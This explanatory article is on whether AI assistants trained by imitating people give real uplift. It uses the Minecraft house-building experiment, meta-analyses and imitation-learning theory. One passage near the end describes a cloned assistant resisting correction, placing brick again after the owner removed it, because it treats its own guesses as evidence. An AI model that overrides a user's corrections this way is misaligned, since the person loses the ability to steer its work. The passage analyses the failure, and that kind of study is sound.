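# When an AI assistant trained to copy people helps them do better than they do alone

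## What the question is and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a program that works with a person on that person's task. One simple way to build one is to record people at work and train the program to do what they did in each situation. Researchers have studied whether people get more done with such an assistant than alone, in settings from video games to customer support. This is a separate question from how faithfully the program copies people.

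Suppose someone builds a small house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. She works alone from a blueprint and needs 200 block actions to finish. Then she builds the same house again with the help of a program, which learned from recordings of a person who watched other builders and helped them well without seeing their blueprints. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of roughly this form. Say the second house takes her 150 actions. The program may have helped, but she had already built that house once and may have needed fewer actions anyway. She may also have spent more minutes on it, because she kept stopping to see what the program was doing. And if the program knocked a hole in the back wall that she never noticed, the 50 actions she saved would overstate how much it helped.

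### Training by imitation

A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and did at each step of a task. Write *s* for the situation at a step and *a* for the action the person took. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on these pairs. The model, or policy, π takes in a situation and gives a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts it until the actions people really took get high probabilities. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

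L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is the sum over all N recorded steps, divided by N. With natural logarithms, a step where the model gave the person's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the theory of this method. In that paper, the recordings include no reward (a score for how well things went), and the demonstrator can follow any policy, good or bad.

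Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a model that has already learned from a much larger body of data. In a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. They then fine-tune it on pairs of prompts and expert answers. The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each token counts as a step in the demonstration. Pretraining gives the model a far better starting point, but the aim of SFT is still to reproduce the expert's answer.

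A cloned assistant is one whose actions come from behavioural cloning or SFT, with no reward signal. Many chatbots are trained further. Zeng and colleagues describe a standard next stage in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded action in each situation. It doesn't measure whether the house got finished or how much of it the builder had to do herself. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in ten recorded steps the helper walks nine times and once places the block that holds up the roof. Copy A gives each walking step a probability of 0.9 and the roof block 0.1, while Copy B gives them 0.7 and 0.9. Copy A has the lower average loss, 0.325 against 0.332, though it will place the roof block only about one time in ten.

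The loss is indirectly linked to the result. If the copy matched the helper exactly, saw everything the helper saw and worked with the same sort of partner, it would achieve what the helper achieved. Foster and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind, which bound how far the copy's result can fall short of the demonstrator's. The bound tightens as recordings accumulate. But these guarantees compare the copy only with the demonstrator, not with how the partner would have managed alone, and a perfect copy of a useless helper would still achieve the best possible loss.

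### Three uses for the same recordings

Worker demonstrations show a person doing the task. A program that copies the worker predicts their next action, then either performs it or suggests it, as autocomplete does for text and code.

Helper demonstrations show a person helping someone else with the task. A program that copies the helper learns when the helper stepped in and what they did. Fine-tuning a chatbot on experts' answers to other people's questions also uses helper demonstrations.

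In the third use, the copy plays the person receiving help rather than the assistant. Developers clone that person to obtain a human model, a program that predicts or simulates them. An assistant can then train with this simulation many thousands of times, receiving a reward whenever the pair does well. The assistant is not itself a clone, because a reward shaped its behaviour. The clone is used only for training, so users never interact with it.

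*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on stock control, built such a simulation with a language model. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on recorded human responses, and the loss fell from 1.92 to 0.35 over three passes through the data. The aim was to simulate a manager of limited rationality, so the training was meant to remove the model's machine precision. The formula is the same as the one above, but it serves a different purpose. Human mistakes are a defect in a program that copies a worker, but a simulated human should make them, because an assistant that has only practised with a faultless partner has had no practice in catching mistakes.

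One set of recordings can serve all three purposes. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions, half of them with a helper present, and used the recordings to make a copy of the builder, a copy of the helper and a human model.

### The unassisted baseline and uplift

The unassisted baseline is how well the same people, or comparable people, do the same task without an assistant. Uplift is assisted performance minus that baseline, with the sign reversed for measures such as time, where less is better.

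Most of the difficulty in measuring uplift is in getting the baseline right. If the same people work both with and without the assistant, they learn the task as they go, so the experimenter has to vary the order to avoid counting gains from practice as help from the assistant. If separate groups are used, the experimenter has to assign people at random to make the groups comparable. If a model of a human replaces the person, the baseline is that model working alone, and the measured uplift applies to real people only as far as the model resembles them. Comparing one assistant with another doesn't measure uplift, because people can still do worse with the better assistant than they would alone.

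Performance can mean several things:

- task success: how much of the house stands, or whether the code runs
- human actions saved
- time taken
- errors found, where the task is to check somebody's work
- ratings, in which people judge how helpful the assistant was

An assistant can reduce the number of actions a person takes while also reducing how much of the task gets done. In one set of simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, a simulated builder working alone took 200 block actions and completed 70.8% of the house on average. With one of the weaker assistants the team tried, which was trained by trial and error rather than by copying people, the same builder took 195 actions and the pair completed 67.9%. The saving of five actions is hardly more than the margin of error, and the pair completed nearly three percentage points less of the house. The builder was therefore slightly less efficient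 with the assistant, taking 2.87 actions per percentage point of house compared with 2.82 alone. The assistant's own net contribution was −3.0% of the house, which means it undid more than it built.

The same difficulty arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. The quality of their documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36%, and the three studies that measured time showed no overall difference. Scoring only the quality of the notes would have made the collaboration look like a clear success.

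### Better than the person alone, or better than either alone

Uplift compares how well a person does with an AI to how well the person does alone. A stricter standard compares the pair with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call beating the first baseline human augmentation and beating the second human–AI synergy.

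Two experiments by the same team show the difference between doing better than people alone and doing better than both people alone and the AI alone. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In the other, people sorted images of birds, and scored 81% alone, against 73% for the AI and 90% for the combination. The uplift over people alone was larger for the hotel reviews, 14 points against 9, yet the hotel-review pairs would have scored four points more by leaving everything to the AI. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) explain why it is often easy to improve on people alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by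 always following its advice, but it is then unclear what the person contributes.

Across the literature, the two standards give opposite answers. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effect sizes. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The combinations scored higher than humans alone by *g* = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. But they scored lower than the better of human and AI, with *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). When the human was better alone, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the human alone, and when the AI was better alone, the combination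 scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

The same team has since published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the data. It covers only generative AI, and its October 2026 run draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The advantage over humans alone is 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). The shortfall against the better party is 0.35 (0.52 to 0.18), though this figure is based on the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself. The pattern therefore holds with a different technology and an almost entirely different set of studies. An earlier result had suggested otherwise, since the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

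The average gain over humans alone is probably somewhat inflated. In both analyses the smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. The shortfall may be partly due to how researchers set up their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Synergy was −0.17 without such feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither number is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so this is only tentative evidence that feedback helps. The effect is plausible, though, because people can hardly learn when to overrule an AI without finding out whether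 their earlier decisions were right.

The pooled averages mix systems of every kind and give no separate estimate for cloned assistants, which developers train by imitation alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and the human made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. House building looks more like those three. The update links a division of labour with better results on both standards, but presents that finding as exploratory.

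The stricter standard does not always apply. The builder's blueprint is hidden from the program, so a program working alone has no information about which house she wants, and there is no sensible "AI alone" score to beat. That leaves uplift as the measure. Where the AI could do the whole job, as in chess or answering a routine customer query, both comparisons are worth making.

### How a mere copy could add anything

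A program that only repeats what people did could still produce uplift, in at least four ways.

The copy can help by doing part of the work, even if it is no better at building than the person it helps. If a house takes 200 block actions and the copy correctly performs 50 of them, the builder has 150 left. Each wrong block reduces this gain, because she has to notice it, break it and perhaps place the right one. The gain is greatest when the work splits into parts that two can do at once and when the next useful step is easy to guess from what is already built.

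A copy can also make each action quicker. Someone who accepts a suggested line of text with one keystroke doesn't have to type it, but does have to read it. If reading a suggestion takes two seconds and typing the line would take ten, suggestions save time overall only when the person can use more than one in five. Below that rate they slow the person down, even if they look like something a human would write.

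People also make slips, which are mistakes they know how to avoid but make through tiredness or haste, and different people tend to make different ones. If most of the people recorded did the right thing in a given situation, a model that always picks the most common action will avoid many errors that each of them sometimes made. This is one way a model can outperform the people it learned from, though it doesn't correct errors that most of them shared.

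Finally, the recordings usually come from other people, some of whom knew things the user does not. A new employee whose assistant suggests what experienced colleagues wrote in similar cases can use knowledge that would otherwise take months to pick up. The assistant only has to be better than the person it is helping, not better than the people it copies, so the uplift should be largest for beginners and close to zero for the experts whose work was recorded.

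## Minecraft house building: an assistant trained to copy an expert helper

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to copy a skilled Minecraft player who was helping other people build houses. They tested it first with a simulated builder and then with 16 people, and it gave almost no help. A human expert doing the same job was very helpful. Another assistant, which the team trained with a reward, helped more than the copy but less than the expert.

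### The building game

The experiments use the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a simplified Minecraft that runs about 100 times as fast as the original and can connect to it when a real person plays. The world is a grid of 11×10×10 positions, or 1,100 in total, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. The player must choose a position to break a block, and both a position and a block type to place one, so breaking and placing alone account for 12,100 actions. In one version of the game players can also hand blocks to each other, which brings the total above 20,000. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, since players can reach only nearby positions and cannot break air.

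The builder sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. The assistant can't see the blueprint or talk with the builder, so it can infer the design only from the builder's actions. More than 10^400 blueprints are possible, far too many to learn one by one, but houses are regular enough for the assistant to make good guesses. A builder who has dug the outline of a rectangle probably wants the inside dug out too, and the assistant can predict much of the second half of a roof from the first. Final decorations are harder to predict because they depend on details that only the blueprint shows.

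Progress has an exact measure. Write *d*(*s*, θ) for the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current world *s* into the blueprint θ. If a step changes the world from *s* to *s*′, the reward is the reduction in that distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whichever player took it. An assistant whose blocks are right with probability *p* gains 2*p* − 1 per block on average, so it should build only where it is more likely to be right than wrong. If it is right six times in ten, every ten blocks it places bring the house two blocks closer to completion. The team used this reward to train the other assistant and to measure how much of each house an assistant contributed, but did not use it to train the cloned assistants.

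The blueprints come from *CraftAssist* (2019), a Facebook project in which Gray, Srinet and colleagues asked people to build any house they liked and recorded the results. Laidlaw's team shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and tested every assistant on a separate set of houses not used in training.

### From 18 recordings to an assistant

Five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, built the houses in the 18 recorded sessions. In nine sessions, the builder worked alone and was told to be quick and efficient. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint or talking to the builder. The same player helped each time, so all the helper demonstrations come from one person.

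Nine sessions are very few for teaching a neural network both what houses look like and how to help build one. The team therefore pretrained the network first, as developers of language models do. To get enough building data, they trained a clone of the builders, which could see the blueprint, on all 18 sessions and had it build 10,000 houses. They then deleted the blueprint from the recordings and trained a second network to predict the clone's next action. To predict well without the blueprint, this network has to infer from a half-finished house what the builder is likely to add.

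Laidlaw and colleagues compare this second network, the pretrained assistant, to the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. It copies the builder, placing a block itself when it is confident that the builder would place that block next. To make the SFT assistant, the team fine-tuned the same network on the helper's actions in the nine assisted sessions.

Both assistants choose their actions at a sampling temperature of 0.3. The program raises each probability to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescales the results to add up to one. This can make an assistant wait more often when its probability is spread over many possible block placements. Suppose a model gives waiting a probability of 40% and gives 5% to placing a block in each of 12 positions. Without the adjustment, it would place a block 60% of the time. But waiting is eight times as probable as any single placement, and raising both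 probabilities to the power 3.3 makes it about 1,000 times as probable, so at a temperature of 0.3 the model waits 99% of the time.

That caution keeps wrong blocks out of the house, but it can hold back correct ones too. If the 12 positions are gaps in the same wall, all 12 blocks belong there, and the assistant still waits. A low temperature makes the assistant wait whether the doubt is about which block comes next or about whether a block belongs in the house at all. The paper doesn't measure how often the assistant held back correct blocks.

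For the fine-tuning, the team tried 540 combinations of settings: three starting points for the network, five lengths of training, three learning rates, three temperatures, and two techniques that could each be on or off. One of these shuffled the block types in the recordings, so that a session with a stone wall could also serve as an example of a brick one. The team tested every combination with a simulated builder on 100 houses, ranked them by how much of the house the assistant built, and tested the best 20 again on 1,000 houses each. The team then picked the version that helped most, though every version had learned only by imitation.

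The winning version trained for 100 passes through the nine sessions, the longest option on the list, so longer training might have improved it. It kept only part of the pretrained network. The last layers, which produce the action probabilities, started from scratch and learned only from the helper.

### Results with a simulated builder

For the main comparison, the team paired each assistant with a simulated builder for 1,000 houses. The simulated builder is a clone of the recorded builders, with some planning added to bring it close to human speed. Working alone, it completed 90.0% of the average house, compared with 70.8% for the simulated builder in the team's earlier trials. The third assistant, the assistance-game assistant, trained in simulation to earn as much reward as possible together with a builder whose blueprint it could not see.

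| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Actions saved | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – | – |
| Pretrained (copies builders) | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 5 (2.0%) | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT (copies the helper) | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 4 (1.6%) | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| Assistance game (trained with a reward) | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 66 (26.9%) | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

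The measured savings with the two clones, 4 and 5 actions, are too small to distinguish from no saving. Each average has a margin of error of 4 actions, so the difference between two of them has a margin of nearly 6. Completion hardly changed either. The SFT assistant's share of 2.9% is well above zero, so it did contribute, but very little. The simulated builder alone needed 245 actions for 90% of a house, so a whole house takes at most about 272 correct actions, and 2.9% of that is at most about eight blocks.

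Fine-tuning on the helper also added very little to what the network had learned from copying builders. The assistant's share of the building rose by 0.6 percentage points, about the size of the combined margin of error, and the builder saved no more actions than before.

The assistance-game assistant saved the builder more than a quarter of the work, and the houses were at least as complete. The builder took 1.93 actions to complete each percentage point of the house, compared with 2.72 alone and 2.67 with the SFT assistant. This assistant's margins on completion and human actions are roughly three times as wide as the others. A test on about 100 houses would produce margins that wide, but the paper reports 1,000 houses for every assistant and does not explain the difference. The saving of 66 actions is still much larger than the wider margin.

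The comparison favours the assistance-game assistant in one respect, because it had trained with the same simulated builder that the team used for the test, while the team had chosen the SFT assistant's settings with a different, slower one. The simulated builder also plans as if the other player will do nothing, whereas a person who sees an assistant start on the roof can go and work on the walls. Neither problem affects a test with real people.

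### Results with sixteen people

Each of the 16 participants built one house from the test set five times. The first build was for practice. They then built the house once alone and once each with the SFT assistant, the assistance-game assistant and an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' project website, none of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before or could see the blueprint. The study was single blind, meaning participants did not know who or what was helping them, or whether the three assistants differed.

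The team used Latin squares to vary the order of the four conditions evenly. Each square contains four different orders, with each condition appearing exactly once in each position. Four squares gave 16 orders, one per participant, so each condition came first for four people, second for four others, and so on.

This balances the effect of practice across the group but not for each person. Someone who built alone first and with the SFT assistant last would seem to save actions because of the assistant, even if practice explained the whole saving. Someone with the reverse order would seem to need more actions with help. These distortions tend to cancel in the average, but they make individual results more variable, so with only 16 people a saving of a few percent would be hard to detect.

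After each assisted build, participants rated the assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The SFT assistant averaged 1.7 ± 0.3, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5, where the margins are 90% confidence intervals. The intervals for the SFT and assistance-game assistants don't overlap, and participants commented that the SFT assistant was not helpful at all. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the assistance-game assistant in one place as rated nearly as helpful as the expert and in another as leaving a sizeable gap. The difference of 0.9 points fits the second description better.

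Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistance-game assistant responded to corrections. In one recorded case, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The builder broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. The builder can therefore correct a repeated mistake with one or two actions instead of a whole row of them.

The objective measure was the number of blocks a participant placed or broke to finish the house, divided by the number the same person needed alone. Participants completed the house each time, so a lower count could not come from leaving part of it unbuilt. Laidlaw and colleagues show the results as box plots on a scale from −40% to +20% and give no average for any assistant, so there is no exact published figure for how much the SFT assistant changed the number of actions people took.

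In the paper's one significance test, people needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone (one-sided t-test, *p* < 0.05). A one-sided test like this checks only for a reduction, so it passes the 5% threshold on weaker evidence than a two-sided test would need. The paper gives no significance test comparing the SFT assistant with building alone, or one assistant's action counts with another's. The case that the SFT assistant gave people no uplift therefore rests on their ratings and comments and on the simulation. That case is still fairly strong, because a large saving would probably have shown up in at least one of these.

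The human study did not include the pretrained assistant, so all the evidence on copying the builders in this game comes from simulation. The paper also does not report building times, and a person could place fewer blocks without finishing sooner.

### What the comparison leaves open

The hidden blueprint cannot fully explain the SFT assistant's failure, because the human expert and the assistance-game assistant couldn't see it either. Network size is also an unlikely explanation, because all the assistants used the same basic design. In one of the earlier trials, the assistance-game assistant chose actions straight from its network, without its usual planning search, and still built 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with the search. A network of this design can evidently represent a helpful policy, even though fine-tuning on the helper did not produce one.

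Too little data is an obvious possible explanation. The nine training sessions all came from the same helper, and more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are usually movements, which leaves fewer useful examples. If the helper placed or broke 100 blocks per house, which is only a guess, the sessions would contain 900 examples of what to build. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test how performance changes with the number of sessions, so we don't know what 90 or 900 sessions would have achieved. Even a comparison of three, six and nine would have given some idea of whether the share built by the assistant was still rising.

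The pretraining data came from a clone that built much more slowly than the people it copied. After ten minutes, the clone had completed 41% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real people. After twenty minutes, it had completed 71%, compared with 95%. The 10,000 recordings also added variety in houses but not in people, because they all came from a model of the same five builders. A language model, by contrast, pretrains on text by a vast number of real authors.

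*CraftAssist* had released recordings of people building 2,586 houses, but Laidlaw's team used only the finished houses, as blueprints. The recordings would have needed some adapting, because many of the houses were too large for the grid and the builders had made up their own designs instead of following a plan. Even so, using the recordings might have produced a better pretrained network.

The assistance-game assistant had far more experience of helping than the SFT assistant. It trained for 500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps, all with an assistant working beside a builder. The SFT assistant's 10,000 pretraining recordings may contain as many steps in total (they would need to average about 820 each), but they show a builder working alone. The SFT assistant could therefore learn about helping only from the nine sessions that came afterwards.

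Unlike the SFT assistant, the assistance-game assistant was also trained to predict the blueprint, and the training program corrected its predictions against the real one. The difference of 23 percentage points in the share the two assistants built could come from the reward, the blueprint training, the millions of steps spent beside a builder, or some combination. The experiment can't separate these causes because it compares two complete training methods.

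Reward and practice weren't enough by themselves either. The team trained assistants with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, for about 4.9 million steps. In the earlier trials with the slower simulated builder, the best of these assistants built only 7.2% of the house, compared with 27.0% for the assistance-game assistant. That was still more than the SFT assistant built in the main comparison.

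The study also did not test the equivalent of a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which follows SFT and uses people's comparisons of answers. Laidlaw and colleagues left this stage out because it is hard to apply to the game. Raters would have to compare single actions, and it is difficult to say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The team argues that language models often do nearly as well after SFT alone as after the full process. Even if that is true of language models, it may not hold here, where the SFT assistant built eight blocks per house. The result therefore counts against this SFT assistant, but does not show what further training on human preferences might have added.

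### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the human study or trained the SFT assistant on more helper recordings. The closest attempt is a public demonstration by Gensyn, a company that develops networks for training AI across many separate computers. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a set-up based on that of Laidlaw's team, in which players built a structure in Minecraft alongside an assistant that could not see the goal. After each session, the program trained an updated assistant on the recording.

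BlockAssist could have gathered recordings from many more than five people, but it did not combine them into one large training set. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, the program trained a personal model on each user's own play, and the user then uploaded the model to a public site. The file list of one such model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, includes a behavioural-cloning component, which suggests that at least some of these assistants were clones. Gensyn kept a leaderboard of participation but does not compare playing with the assistant to playing alone. It has since discontinued the project.

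Theoretical research on assistance games has also continued, including two 2026 papers that do not repeat the Minecraft experiment. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a human and an assistant who play together many times, where the assistant sees the human's actions but not the information behind them. The researchers prove that both can learn while playing and that, over enough rounds, their average result will approach at least 63% of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses block building as its running example, with two possible target shapes instead of 10^400.

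Larger sets of Minecraft recordings are available for trying the experiment with more data. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) provides synchronised video, game sound, speech, mouse movements and keystrokes from people playing together. Such recordings may well include people helping one another, but ordinary play has no blueprint to show which actions brought the other person closer to what they wanted.

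The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which *MDC-R* (2025) describes, does have a known target. It contains 509 sessions, more than fifty times as many as Laidlaw's team had with a helper, on a grid of almost the same size. One player sees the target structure and gives instructions but cannot place blocks. The other player does all the building without seeing the target. An assistant trained to copy the builder could learn to follow spoken or written directions, but it would have no examples of sharing the work with another builder.

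## Why copying a helper's actions can fail to produce help

The Minecraft experiment could not show whether the copied helper failed because it had too few recordings to learn from or for a more fundamental reason. Theory and other experiments suggest four reasons a helper that closely copies good actions can still help poorly. Its errors can build up over a session, it may lack information that the demonstrator had, it can treat its own guesses as evidence about what the user wants, and its partners may behave unlike the people in the recordings. More recordings reduce only some of these problems.

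### Errors that build up

Suppose a copy picks the helper's action 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance that it matches the helper at every step is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The greater problem is that one slip can lead to more. The recordings cover only the situations that the helper got into, and a slip can put the copy in a situation that none of them contains. For example, if the helper never misplaces a block, the recordings don't show how to remove a misplaced one. The copy's error rate in such situations may be far above 1%.

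Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the copy's probability of a wrong action in the situations the demonstrator meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then, compared with the demonstrator:

extra cost ≤ εT²

The bound grows with the square of T because one slip can add cost at every later step. By step *t* the copy has had *t* chances to slip, so the probability that it is already off course is at most ε*t*. In the worst case, every step off course costs 1. Adding up ε*t* over all T steps gives about εT²/2, which is within the bound. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. If the copy could recover from every slip immediately, the expected extra cost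 would be only 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

The standard remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the copy reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger trains a first copy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the copy reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

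After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *u*Tε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in the copy's own situations, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* is as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the length.

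House building should suit DAgger, because a player can undo a wrong block with one action. To use it, the experienced player would have to watch the copy work beside a builder and say, at each step, which action they would have chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect compounding errors in another of their clones, the simulated builder that worked much more slowly than real people.

For years the squared term was the usual argument against behavioural cloning. The 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues shows that it often disappears. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step and works out how much damage it could do. Foster and colleagues start from the number of recordings and work out how likely the copy is to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole episode. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a copy trained with the logarithmic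 loss given earlier, they prove that:

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, *n* is the number of recorded episodes, R is the largest total reward an episode can give, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and episode length does not appear in it.

The shortfall can still depend on the episode's length through the other terms. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square. The number of policies stays manageable only if one network makes the decisions at every step, which is nearly always the case in practice. The set of policies must also contain the demonstrator's own.

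Human helpers are harder to copy because they vary. When a demonstrator varies, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that can question the demonstrator, as DAgger does.

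The experiments used artificial experts. As the theory predicts, copies of experts at making a stick figure walk and at playing the Atari game Beamrider did no worse in longer episodes. But copies of an expert at closing brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the expert's policy needed a more complex network as the sequences grew.

With only nine recordings, the formula gives no useful guarantee. Even with just two candidate policies and δ set at 5%, its upper bound on the shortfall is 3.9R, which is more than the largest possible loss, R. Bounds like this are loose, and a real copy may do far better.

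### Information the copy lacks

Foster and colleagues' main guarantee fails when no available policy can reproduce the demonstrator's. This can happen even with a very large network if the demonstrator saw something the copy does not, such as the blueprint the Minecraft builders had.

Write θ for the hidden goal, *s* for the current situation and *h* for the history of everything the assistant has seen so far. A worker who knows the goal takes action *a* with probability π_H(*a* | *s*, θ). A copy that trains on the worker's recordings with the goal removed approaches the following policy as the data grows:

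π(a | h) = Σ p(θ | h) π_H(a | s, θ)

For each possible goal, the formula multiplies the probability that the worker would choose this action if that were the goal by the probability of the goal given the history, then adds up the results. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula for copies that learn from recordings alone. It is a poor way to choose actions, even though it predicts the worker very well.

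Suppose the next block in a wall is brick under one plan and stone under the other, and the history makes brick 60% likely. A worker who knew the plan would always place the right block. The copy imitates such workers without knowing the plan, so it places brick 60% of the time and stone 40% of the time, and is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. At +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, it earns 0.04 per block on average, while always placing brick would earn 0.2. If the corner of the wall is brick under both plans, placing brick there earns 1.

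When the likelier of two plans has probability *p*, matching probabilities earns (2*p* − 1)² per block and the best guess earns 2*p* − 1. As the goal becomes clearer, matching earns a larger share of what the best guess earns. When *p* is 0.9, matching earns 0.64, which is four fifths of the 0.8 that the best guess earns.

The choice between brick and stone matters less than the choice of which part to build. People who know the plan have no reason to start with the parts that every plan shares, such as the corner. Suppose they place the corner block next only one time in five. A copy that does the same averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.23 per block, while an assistant that went to the corner first would get 1. That assistant could then watch what the builder did with the wall before joining in. The copy has no examples of asking or waiting to find out the plan, because the people in the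 recordings already knew it.

Lowering the sampling temperature only partly solves the problem, although it can make a chess model stronger than the people it copies. In the brick example, it moves the copy from matching towards the best guess. But once the corner is an option, the most probable action is to place brick in the wall, at 0.48. A copy that always took the most probable action would earn 0.2, slightly less than before. A separate rule for when to act can stop the copy from acting when the decision is close to a coin toss. But to find the corner block, an assistant has to compare the expected results of its actions, as the assistance-game assistant did.

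These points don't fully apply when the helper being copied faced the same uncertainty as the copy, as the Minecraft expert did. The formula does fit the pretraining data exactly, because that data came from a simulated builder that knew the plan.

### The copy's own actions as evidence

The formula depends on p(θ | *h*), and the history *h* includes past actions. In the recordings, someone who knew the goal took those actions, so they are good evidence of the goal. Once the copy starts to act, some of the actions in the history are its own guesses. It learned from histories in which every action was informed, so it treats its guesses as equally good evidence.

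Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Without the expert's knowledge, the model chooses a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, because the expert's box always did, although the true probability is one half.

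The same error can make an assistant resist correction. Suppose the recordings show workers who know whether a wall should be brick or stone and who place the right material nine times in ten. The owner immediately removes half of the wrong blocks and, by mistake, one in ten of the right ones. A copy that doesn't know the plan then takes a worker's place. Brick and stone are equally likely to be the right material. The copy happens to place brick, and the owner removes the block.

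Only the removal is evidence about the plan. It has a probability of 0.1 if the wall should be brick and 0.5 if it should be stone, so the probability of brick should fall from one half to one sixth. But the copy also treats its own choice of brick as evidence. A worker would choose brick with a probability of 0.9 under the brick plan and 0.1 under the stone plan, so the weights become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for brick and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for stone. This gives the brick plan a probability of 64%, and the copy places brick again 61% of the time. With the correct probabilities for the two plans, it would do so 23% of the time.

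Ortega and colleagues show a longer version with five slot machines. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time. That machine pays out on 75% of plays and each of the others on 25%. A model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. In one of those two, it played the same wrong machine 19 times, although only five of the 20 rounds paid out. When the model used the payouts but did not count its own choices as evidence, it played the best machine in 14 of the last 15 plays across three other runs. These six runs illustrate the problem but are too few to measure how often it occurs.

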